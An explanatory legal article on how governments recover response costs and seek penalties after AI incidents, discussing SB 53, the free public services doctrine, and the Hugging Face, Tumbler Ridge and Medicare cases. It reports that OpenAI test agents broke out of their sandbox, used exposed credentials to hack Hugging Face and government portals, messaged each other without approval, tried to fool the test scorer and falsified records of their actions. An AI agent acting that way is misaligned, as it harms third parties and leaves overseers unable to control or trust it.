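# Recovery of State Costs and Civil Penalties for AI Safety Incidents

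## What does a government pay for when an AI system causes an incident?

Cost recovery is a legal claim in which a government asks the party responsible for an emergency to repay what the public spent on it. A civil penalty is money a company pays the state for breaking a legal duty, without a criminal conviction and regardless of what any victim lost. Governments have long used both against polluters and companies whose equipment starts fires. Both recently became relevant to AI developers. California and a few other American states now have safety laws for the most powerful AI models, and in July 2026 AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another firm's computers. The public pays part of the cost of investigators, emergency staff and repairs after such an event.

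### Frontier models and critical safety incidents

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the largest foundation models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, including later rounds of refinement. Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

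Many frontier models can work as autonomous agents. Given a goal, an agent plans its own steps, runs programs and uses websites without a person approving each action. A developer can start thousands of copies at once.

SB 53 obliges frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

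- Someone without authority gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

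A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

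The billion dollars refers to damaged or lost property. A fall in a company's share price does not count, and the definition does not mention what public bodies spend on a response. A state could therefore spend heavily on an event that never qualifies as a critical safety incident. The bill once covered more incidents, but according to an analysis by the California Legislature, an amendment limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

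### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and had cut the agents off from the internet. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents began exploiting a flaw in an internal service on July 8 and reached the internet through it. They collected login credentials that other people had left exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private data and code. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI describes the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

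The best count of the agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents found a way to message each other without OpenAI's approval, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they seem to have been looking for information that would help them fool the test's automatic scorer. These are estimates, because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they call often unreliable. OpenAI accepted the figure of 700 as accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

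The Examiner says the attack lasted six days, which fits the whole period from the first messages on July 8 to July 13. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, it lasted roughly two and a half days, which fits the intrusion alone.

Hugging Face found the intruders itself and announced the breach on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI raised its own alarm on July 19, about its internal systems. The next day the two companies compared their findings and discovered that credentials in OpenAI's files were ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. It has since conceded that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. In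 late June, for example, its staff noticed odd activity from the same test and let the run continue.

This incident could count as a critical safety incident only under the deception category, because none of the accounts reports an injury and nobody has put the damage anywhere near a billion dollars. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found each element of that category uncertain. They noted that public reporting did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR later reported that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. These findings strengthen the case for deception but do much less to establish the last element, materially increased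 catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest to satisfy.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, more than two weeks before METR published, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

### Who bore the costs

Private organizations bore most of the known expense. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists, while its own teams worked around the clock. OpenAI paid lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, and rebuilt part of its research infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, wrote that the affair was costing OpenAI millions. METR took no payment, but its investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave them.

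Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power to the Hugging Face community's cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He did not sue. OpenAI said it was already helping Hugging Face, but had not publicly agreed to the request when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared.

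Public bodies also worked on the incident. Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement agencies, and California legislators held a hearing. The state's attorney general opened an investigation, issued subpoenas and then sued. The complaint lists eight government lawyers besides the attorney general. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled by mid-November.

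Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor the press accounts of the hearing and the lawsuit give the cost of this public work, whether for police time, the attorney general's staff or the emergency office. A government would first have to establish those figures to claim repayment.

### Five kinds of public cost

**Emergency response** covers spending in the first hours and days on police, ambulances, fire crews, government cyber teams, overtime and temporary shelter. The Hugging Face incident seems to have needed little of it, because the victim was a technology company with its own security staff. The government would have spent much more if the same agents had been inside a hospital network or an ambulance dispatch system.

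**Investigation** is the clearest public cost in this case. It covers forensic work, interviews, subpoenas, hearings and lawyers. AI incidents look expensive to investigate because the evidence consists of enormous machine records, most of which the developer holds. METR's three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises with over a thousand transcripts, and the $400,000 of credits does not include their wages. They had the company's cooperation, but a state may have to fight for the same material. California alleges that OpenAI's responses to its subpoenas contained little that wasn't already public, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

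**Repair of public systems** means restoring government computers, records and equipment. Here the repairs to Hugging Face's systems were a private expense. But the state's complaint also alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If that is right, public agencies may have had to check and secure their own systems.

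**Long-term care and rebuilding** covers medical treatment, disability support, counselling, housing and reconstruction. No such costs appear in the accounts of the Hugging Face incident. In the disasters SB 53 addresses, with more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, this could easily become the largest item. It is also the hardest to include in a claim, since much of the money is spent years after the event.

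The state pays for **standing supervision** whether or not an incident occurs. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must run a reporting system, review the reports, receive developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and publish an annual summary starting in 2027. The attorney general must report each year on whistleblower complaints, and the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions. As enacted in 2025, the act does not charge developers a fee for this work.

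### Six ways of charging a developer

A government that wants a developer to bear some of these costs can choose among six legal instruments. They differ in what triggers them, how the sum is calculated, and where the money goes. The table shows the usual pattern, but details vary by statute.

| Instrument | What triggers it | How the sum is measured | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost recovery | Public spending on an incident for which the law makes the developer answerable | The response costs, usually limited to reasonable ones | The agency that spent the money, or the public treasury |
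| Damages | A loss that the developer wrongfully caused, or caused under a rule of strict liability (no proof of carelessness needed) | The claimant's own loss; punitive damages may come on top | The injured party, which can be a government whose property suffered |
| Civil penalty | Breach of a legal duty | A statutory amount or ceiling, often per violation and adjusted for severity | The state |
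| Disgorgement | Profit from unlawful conduct | The developer's gain | The state or the victims, depending on the law |
| Abatement | A continuing public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares | The cost of ending the nuisance | Whoever does the work, sometimes through a fund; the developer may do it itself |
| Regulatory fee | Belonging to the class of companies under supervision | A share of the regulator's budget, or a fixed charge | The regulator |

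The amounts can differ widely. Suppose an AI agent under test disables a county's ambulance dispatch computers. The state spends $3 million on emergency staff and investigators, and the county spends $5 million on new machines. The developer had gained $8 million by unlawfully skipping a safeguard. Cost recovery would return $3 million to the state, and damages would bring the county $5 million. Disgorgement would take $8 million from the developer, even though neither the state nor the county lost that much. A penalty under SB 53 could not exceed $1 million per violation, whatever the damage. An abatement order would depend on whether the faulty testing still endangered other people, and the developer would have owed a regulatory fee even if the dispatch system had never failed. These items can overlap. If a cost-recovery statute covered repairs, the county could not expect to collect the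 same $5 million again as damages.

California's suit combines several of the six categories. Its title lists abatement and civil penalties, and IBTimes UK reports that it also seeks disgorgement and the restoration of money or property acquired through unfair competition. The listed remedies do not include repayment of what the state spent responding to the incident. Delangue requested a voluntary contribution in kind, which fits none of the categories, though its purpose is closest to abatement.

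What a government has to prove depends on the legal instrument it uses. To recover costs, it must link the developer to the incident and the incident to an expense. In the Hugging Face case, the first link is unusually strong because OpenAI agrees that its agents carried out the attack. The second is harder to prove. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general's inquiry also covers those episodes, so an hour of a state lawyer's time may relate to several incidents.

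A government may be able to seek a civil penalty by showing only that a developer broke a legal duty. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek one from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident, or departs from its own published safety framework. The state does not have to show that it spent any money. But a developer that has met all of these duties owes no penalty under the act, however much the public has paid to clean up damage caused by its model.

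## Can a government recover its emergency costs under existing law?

A government that cannot seek a penalty may still sue a developer for its emergency costs, but in the United States it will usually lose. American courts follow the free public services doctrine, or municipal cost recovery rule, under which a government cannot make a wrongdoer pay for the police, fire and rescue work that the wrongdoing made necessary. Judges made this rule, and a legislature can override it. No court appears to have applied it to an AI developer, but a court may have to decide whether to do so in British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI over a school shooting.

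### A derailment and a blockade

The leading case began on March 31, 1981, when four tank cars of liquefied petroleum gas derailed near Flagstaff, Arizona. The fire department evacuated people up to a mile away in case the gas leaked or exploded. The city spent $41,954.81 on overtime, equipment, medical staff and food for the evacuees, then sued the railroad to recover the money. It argued that the railroad had been negligent, that carrying the gas was an ultrahazardous activity for which the railroad was liable even if it had been careful, or both.

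The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arizona, California and other western states, ruled for the railroad in *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Ry. Co.* (1983). The judges thought that taxes already spread the cost of emergency services fairly and sensibly, even if another arrangement might be more precise. Businesses and their insurers had also planned on the understanding that cities do not bill for these services, and the judges thought any change should come from a legislature. They saw some force in the economic argument that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost, but doubted that they had the information to identify that party.

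They added that the result would be the same for negligence and for ultrahazardous activity. This matters for AI because many proposals would make developers strictly liable for certain harms. A strict liability law that didn't mention public response costs could leave a government unable to recover them, as Flagstaff was.

The ruling was only a prediction of what Arizona's own courts would decide, since none had faced the question. It became influential anyway, and a Georgia appeals court later called it the seminal case in the field.

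California's version came out of a lawsuit over a protest. In September 1981, demonstrators blockaded Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant then under construction. San Luis Obispo County sued the Abalone Alliance, Greenpeace and others for over $700,000 in extra costs. It alleged that the demonstrators had trespassed, blocked public roads and approached the plant by boat, and that more than 100 sheriff's deputies had to protect people in the area. The trial judge dismissed the claim before hearing evidence and ordered the county to pay $82,500 towards the defendants' legal fees. The California Court of Appeal upheld both decisions in *County of San Luis Obispo v. Abalone Alliance* (1986).

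The county had tried several ways around the rule:

- It relied on California's public nuisance statutes. The court replied that these let a government stop a nuisance but do not let it collect the cost of doing so.
- It cited its general power to sue, which the court found too general to authorize this kind of claim.
- It cited a highway law under which owners pay for the removal of encroachments. That law covers structures and objects, the court said, and not human beings.
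- It argued that the protesters had interfered with its deputies' employment contracts. But the deputies had done their jobs, and the county had simply paid them for more hours.

The judges also drew on a 1984 decision against the District of Columbia, which had sought the cost of rescue and cleanup after an Air Florida plane crashed into the Potomac River. The court in that case said that funding services through taxes is a legislative choice, and that a government that wants repayment can pass a statute to get it.

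The railroad in *Flagstaff* was accused of carelessness, but the county in *Abalone Alliance* said the protesters had broken the law on purpose and wanted to make the plant more expensive. The county still couldn't charge them for the deputies. A state may therefore face the same obstacle even if it proves that a developer knew about a danger and ignored it.

Later California courts have kept the rule. *Can a plaintiff recover law enforcement costs under the guise of damages*, a page from the legal research service Alexi, excerpts two appeal rulings. In 1990, judges in a nuisance case read *Abalone Alliance* as barring law enforcement costs "under the guise of 'damages'". In 1993, judges repeated that a government needs legislation to recover such costs, while imposing a penalty. The difference between costs and penalties may explain why California's suit over the Hugging Face incident does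 not include response costs.

### Criticism and exceptions

Lytton's *Should Government Be Allowed to Recover the Costs of Public Services* argues for abolishing the doctrine on grounds of fairness, efficiency and the proper limits of judicial policy-making. Its subtitle refers to "tort subsidies", which the Flagstaff derailment illustrates. If the railroad was careless, the city's taxpayers covered nearly $42,000 of the cost of its carelessness, and the railroad had less reason to be careful next time.

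The argument about expectations is also somewhat circular, since companies don't expect these bills partly because courts refuse to allow them. Spreading a loss through taxes doesn't help prevent the next one, and a large frontier developer can spread losses too, through its prices and insurance.

The argument for leaving the matter to legislatures is stronger. A judge who dropped the doctrine would have to decide which services a wrongdoer pays for, whether to cap the amount, and whether the fire department should bill someone who accidentally starts a kitchen fire. A legislature can settle these questions in advance and limit the charge to particular industries. But it has to act before the incident to avoid a dispute over whether the charge applies to past conduct.

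Statutes are the main exception. For example, the City of San Luis Obispo's municipal code has a chapter on liability for the cost of responding to hazardous spills, which includes the section *Recovery of costs where real property is not the subject of enforcement*. This is the approach the judges recommended, and the city is in the county that lost the Diablo Canyon case.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of computer intrusions, including government bodies, sue the intruder for the reasonable cost of responding, assessing the damage and restoring their systems, once losses reach $5,000 within a year. But its main offences require intentional or knowing conduct, and it rules out claims for negligent software design. If an AI agent breaks into a computer against its developer's wishes, the developer can argue that it never intended any access.

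**Damage to the government's own property** is the second exception. The California judges in *Abalone Alliance* quoted a standard torts textbook, which says that a government can sue like any other owner when someone damages its property. In the earlier example, an AI agent disables a county's ambulance dispatch computers. The county could sue for the $5 million cost of its new machines, but without a statute the state could not recover the $3 million it spent on emergency staff and investigators.

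In California, a government suing for **nuisance** on behalf of the public cannot get damages for money it has already spent. It can get an order to end the nuisance, which may require the defendant to pay for work still to be done. An owner whose property the nuisance has injured can seek both damages and an order, but a government in that position can already use the property exception.

### British Columbia's suit against OpenAI

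In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in northeastern British Columbia. Two were the shooter's mother and half-brother, who died at home. The others were five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, where the shooter also died. The school never reopened, and demolition began in August.

OpenAI banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. On September 21, 2026, the province and the local school district sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and associated companies in federal court in San Francisco. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* lists claims of negligence, liability for a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia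 sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports eight counts in all.

The province makes two kinds of accusation. The first is that OpenAI failed to warn. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers judged the shooter a credible risk and recommended referring the shooter to the authorities, but that the company's leaders refused because the case did not meet their threshold of a credible and imminent threat. The shooter then continued with a second account. OpenAI has cited the shooter's privacy, but the province replies that the company's privacy policy allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public.

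Second, the province alleges that ChatGPT itself was unsafe and reinforced the shooter's violent thinking. It also criticizes the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour, for advising ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". None of this has been proved, and it is disputed whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI says that it saw no evidence of an imminent attack when it closed the account, and that it would have reported the account under the guidelines it adopted later. In April, Altman wrote to the town's residents that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* reports.

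The families and witnesses have their own lawsuits in California. Mediation failed before the province sued. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI, saying it had walked away, while the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it would continue to engage in good faith (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away*, 2026). OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' cases (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Its lawyers say any case about the deaths and injuries belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

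By November 9, OpenAI was trying to end the province's case as well, and the province had filed its opposition. The province's main argument is that the most important evidence, including the shooter's chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). No ruling on this has been reported yet. In the victims' cases, a judge ordered the chat logs unsealed in December, over OpenAI's objection (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

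### Which of the province's costs could survive?

The province wants compensation for its emergency response and for a replacement school and wellness centre. According to its complaint, the federal and provincial governments have each committed $100 million to new construction, presumably in Canadian dollars. If the court applies California law, the costs divide roughly as follows.

| Cost | Would the doctrine bar it? | The province's best argument |
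|---|---|---|
| Police, ambulances and other emergency response | Almost certainly | California courts should abandon or narrow the rule |
| Replacement school | Not if the court treats it as damage to public property | The attack made the building unusable, and any owner could sue for that |
| Wellness centre | Probably, if it is a new public service | It replaces something that the attack destroyed |

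The cost of the emergency response is the easiest to classify because it closely resembles the costs claimed unsuccessfully in *Flagstaff* and *Abalone Alliance*. Calling ChatGPT a defective product would probably not help, since the judges in *Flagstaff* said the legal theory made no difference. The same objection would apply to the cost of the police investigation and, if the province claimed for them, to the extra counselling and mental health services it has provided in the town.

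The school is the province's strongest item and the one Attorney General Niki Sharma has emphasized most. It helps that the school district is a co-plaintiff, because the district can say it lost its own building. But OpenAI could reply that public authorities chose to demolish the school and that the shooting itself did not destroy it. If the structure was still sound, a court might see the loss as purely financial, which negligence law often refuses to compensate. Even an owner who wins normally gets the cost of repair or the fall in the property's value, which may be far less than the price of a new school.

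A new wellness centre for the survivors is harder to fit into the property exception, because it would be a tax-funded service to residents, like the food and medical staff that Flagstaff provided to its evacuees. The province would have a better claim if the old school had contained similar facilities.

OpenAI could separately argue that the province is claiming someone else's money when it seeks the federal $100 million, since Canada's federal government is not among the reported plaintiffs. In *Abalone Alliance*, the court also rejected claims by taxpayers and electricity customers over losses that belonged to the county, the state and the power company. The province has a decent answer in the collateral source rule, under which help from a third party generally doesn't reduce what a wrongdoer owes the victim.

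The province also wants punitive damages, safety changes to ChatGPT and the shooter's chat logs. None of these is a response cost, so the doctrine doesn't apply to them directly. But punitive damages require an underlying claim for actual loss, so the court couldn't award them if it rejected every item of compensation.

### What suing in California changes

San Francisco would be an odd place to sue if the aim were only to recover emergency costs. *Abalone Alliance* is a California precedent, and appeals from the federal court there go to the Ninth Circuit, which decided *Flagstaff*. A federal judge applying California law would normally follow the state's appeal courts unless the judge had good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree. But the judge must first decide whose law governs, and could apply British Columbia's law to some issues while keeping the case in California.

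The province has other reasons for choosing California. Sharma told reporters that "the decision not to report happened in California". She also hopes a case in the industry's home state will lead to safer products. A California court has more direct power over OpenAI's staff and records, and a judgment there would be easier to collect.

A Canadian court would also probably award much less than an American one, according to The Standard. The gap should be largest for punitive damages, because a school costs the same to build whichever court hears the case.

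British Columbia could instead have passed a new statute and sued at home. When the province announced in July that it had hired lawyers, Sharma compared the planned action to its earlier cases against tobacco and pharmaceutical companies, the Western Standard reported. For both, the province had passed special laws giving itself a right to recover health care costs. It is relying on ordinary tort claims against OpenAI, so an American doctrine about fire departments could decide part of the case.

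OpenAI took the opposite position on location when Canadian news organizations sued it for copyright infringement in Ontario, arguing that the United States was clearly the better place for the case. Ontario's appeal court disagreed, as Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) explains. The two positions can be reconciled, since OpenAI maintained that most of the alleged copying took place outside Ontario, whereas the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened in British Columbia, where the victims and the school are.

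OpenAI's defeat in Ontario may help it in San Francisco. An American judge will generally give up a case to a foreign court only if that court can hear it. The Ontario judges held that OpenAI could be carrying on business in the province without a physical presence there, according to Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026). Their decision does not bind courts in British Columbia, but OpenAI can cite it as evidence that Canadian courts can hear claims against it.

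### The Medicare portal in Australia

Australia's incident did far less harm than the shooting, and its link to OpenAI is much clearer. Early on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent that lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

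OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12 but did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until September 10. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long".

Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia investigated the incident overnight and confirmed the weakness in the portal. The government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. The responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also hacked a New South Wales government website in June.

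Australia does not appear to have asked OpenAI to repay any of this, and the press accounts give no total for the public cost. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and the sum may be too small to justify a lawsuit. OpenAI spends more than US$500,000 a day on its own review of its agents' activity, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*.

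If Australia sued in California, as British Columbia did, its best claim would be for the time Services Australia's staff spent checking and securing the agency's own servers. The agency could present this time as a cost it bore as the servers' owner, although a small test file is weak evidence of damage. OpenAI could reply that the weakness existed before its agent found it, so the agency would have had to fix it anyway. Moving the data off an outdated system looks more like an upgrade than a repair. The taskforce and the intelligence agency's work are closer to public services, for which the American doctrine allows no recovery. An Australian court would apply its own law and would not be bound by that doctrine.

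A criminal case could be another way to recover the money. Under Australia's Crimes Act, a court that convicts someone of a federal offence can order them to repay the national government for expenses the offence caused. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the taskforce is examining whether anyone broke Australian law, which prohibits computer intrusions. But government sources told the Australian broadcaster ABC that they thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken the law. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Its reported priorities are to make developers responsible for what their autonomous agents do and to toughen sanctions, but don't include repaying the agencies that respond.

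## What would a cost-recovery statute for AI incidents contain?

A cost-recovery statute for AI incidents would have to list the public expenses that a developer must repay and specify whether even a careful developer must repay them. No enacted or proposed AI law appears to contain a cost-recovery clause. A search of published comparisons of frontier AI laws, news reports on pending bills and academic work on AI liability found none, although summaries can omit minor clauses. Legislators would probably have to borrow from older laws on fires, chemical waste, oil spills and tobacco.

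The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as providing oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* compares six state bills with the European Union's code of practice and two voluntary frameworks. All of them include safety plans and risk assessments, and most also require incident reports, but repayment of response costs is not a shared element.

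Some of these laws are meant to bring in the emergency services, whose response taxpayers would pay for. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this deadline and California's 24-hour one as ways to let the state respond quickly.

Pending bills deal with problems other than recovering state costs. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes one bill that would make chatbot providers liable to injured users even if they had taken all reasonable care, and another that would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation. An Illinois proposal, SB 3444, would excuse developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety plans. OpenAI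 supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. A draft bill in the US Senate would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, the bill could also override a state's cost-recovery statute.

The closest attempt at such a statute may have been SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have let the attorney general sue for damages. But California courts don't normally treat law enforcement costs as damages, so the state would probably have needed more explicit wording to recover those costs.

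### California's fire law

Under the free public services doctrine, a California fire department has no claim against someone who starts a fire unless a statute creates one. Section 13009 of the state's Health and Safety Code does so. Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 13009* and FindLaw's copy of a companion section, 13009.1, set out the procedure:

1. The agency shows that a person set a fire, or let one escape, through negligence or by breaking the law.
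2. It adds up what it spent on fighting the fire and on rescue or emergency medical services.
3. Under section 13009.1, it adds the cost of investigating the fire, writing reports and collecting the money.
4. The total becomes a debt, which the agency collects as if the person had agreed to it in a contract.

The Sherpa Fire showed how large the debt can be. In June 2016, a faulty fireplace filled a cabin at a conference centre in Santa Barbara County with smoke. An employee, Charles Cook, carried a smouldering log outside, and embers fell on dry vegetation, starting a fire that burned 7,474 acres. CalFire, the state fire agency, spent about $12.2 million on the fire and sued Cook and the centre's owner.

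The owner argued that only Cook could owe the money. In 1971, the legislature had removed section 13009's reference to a neighbouring section, which covers people who start fires "personally or through another", and the owner read this change as ending employers' liability. Justice Groban, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, rejected this reading in *Presbyterian Camp and Conference Centers, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2021). Employers had been liable for their employees' negligence at work for well over a century, and the court would not assume that the legislature had ended this liability without clearly saying so. The case had not gone to trial, so the court took CalFire's account of the facts as true.

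A state with a similar AI law could hold a company responsible if an engineer carelessly left a test environment open to the internet. The company's liability is less clear if every engineer was careful and the agent got out on its own. An AI agent is not an employee, and the court declined to decide whether the fire law covers other forms of liability for someone else's acts.

Copying the words "through another" would leave unclear whether a developer is responsible when its agent breaks out of a test. The judges thought the phrase usually covers people who direct someone else to act, and the developer in this case has given no such direction. To cover it, a legislature would have to write that a developer is responsible for its agents' acts, including those nobody ordered.

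### Superfund and the Oil Pollution Act

The federal Superfund law of 1980, formally CERCLA, applies to hazardous waste and does not require proof of negligence. Section 107 makes four groups liable: the current owner or operator of a contaminated site, those who owned or ran it when the waste arrived, those who arranged for disposal there, and transporters who chose the site. The government may step in when a dangerous substance is "released or about to be released", according to Environmental Law Reporter's outline of the law.

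The government then claims all its costs of removal and longer-term cleanup that are "not inconsistent with" a national contingency plan, according to the official text from GovInfo. Courts read this double negative to mean that the defendant must show that the government departed from the plan. Private parties can also recover their necessary costs, but they must show that they followed the plan.

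The government does not have to trace specific chemical waste to a particular company. Congress deleted wording on causation from an earlier draft of the law, and the court in *United States v. Monsanto* (1988) assumed it did so because wastes mix and move, which makes tracing them technically infeasible.

The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in 1990 after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, also imposes strict liability. It applies to a spill or a "substantial threat" of one. The party responsible for the ship or facility owes removal costs and several kinds of damages, including the net cost of extra public services during or after the cleanup, such as protection from fire, safety and health hazards. A state or local government can recover that cost, so Congress displaced the free public services doctrine for oil spills in a single clause.

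The act also limits how much a company owes. For ships and onshore plants, the limit covers removal costs and damages together. For an offshore rig, it covers only damages, originally up to $75 million, and the operator must pay all removal costs. The limit does not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill, or if the company fails to report the spill or refuses to cooperate with the cleanup.

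The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, built up largely from a tax on oil, pays for urgent removal work and then seeks repayment from the responsible company, so responders can start before anyone has settled who is liable. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that the companies in the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill relied on the government's emergency services and funds, even if they eventually repaid the government. A company that expects this help has less reason to maintain its own response teams, and billing it for the government's costs restores only some of that incentive.

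### Disasters caused on purpose

The Stafford Act governs federal disaster relief in the United States. Under section 317, a person who intentionally causes a condition that leads to a declared disaster or emergency is liable to the federal government for its reasonable response costs, to the extent that the intentional act caused them.

This provision would rarely help after an AI incident. The president must first declare a disaster or emergency, and only the federal government can bring a claim. It must also prove intent. If an AI agent attacks a hospital while trying to pass a test, the developer did not intend the emergency, and the agent is not a person whom the government can sue. The provision would cover a criminal who deliberately uses a model to attack a power grid, but that criminal would probably be unable to pay what a court awards.

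### British Columbia's tobacco law

British Columbia could show that cigarettes cause cancer, but it could not easily prove which tobacco company's wrongdoing had caused which patient's illness. Its Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act removed the need to prove this. *The Much Broader Future Of Cost Recovery Litigation In British Columbia* (Feder, 2024) describes how the Act works.

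The province must prove that a manufacturer broke a duty it owed to people in British Columbia, for example by misleading them about the risks. The court then presumes that people would not have been exposed to the product without that breach. If exposure can cause a disease, the court also presumes that it caused the disease in some of them. The province can then use statistics to calculate the health care costs of the whole exposed population. Manufacturers usually cannot demand an individual's medical records, though they may obtain a statistically meaningful sample of records.

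The act also covers wrongs committed before it passed, which could interest British Columbia, since it is already suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A court struck down the first version of the act, from 1997, because it reached too far outside the province, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a revised version in 2005. A law aimed at a decision made in OpenAI's San Francisco offices could meet the same objection, so it would be safer to base the law on duties owed to people in British Columbia.

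Canadian provinces waited a long time for payment on their tobacco claims. None of the claims had reached trial by July 2024. In March 2025, an Ontario judge approved a settlement under which three manufacturers will pay C$32.5 billion, most of it to the provinces and territories.

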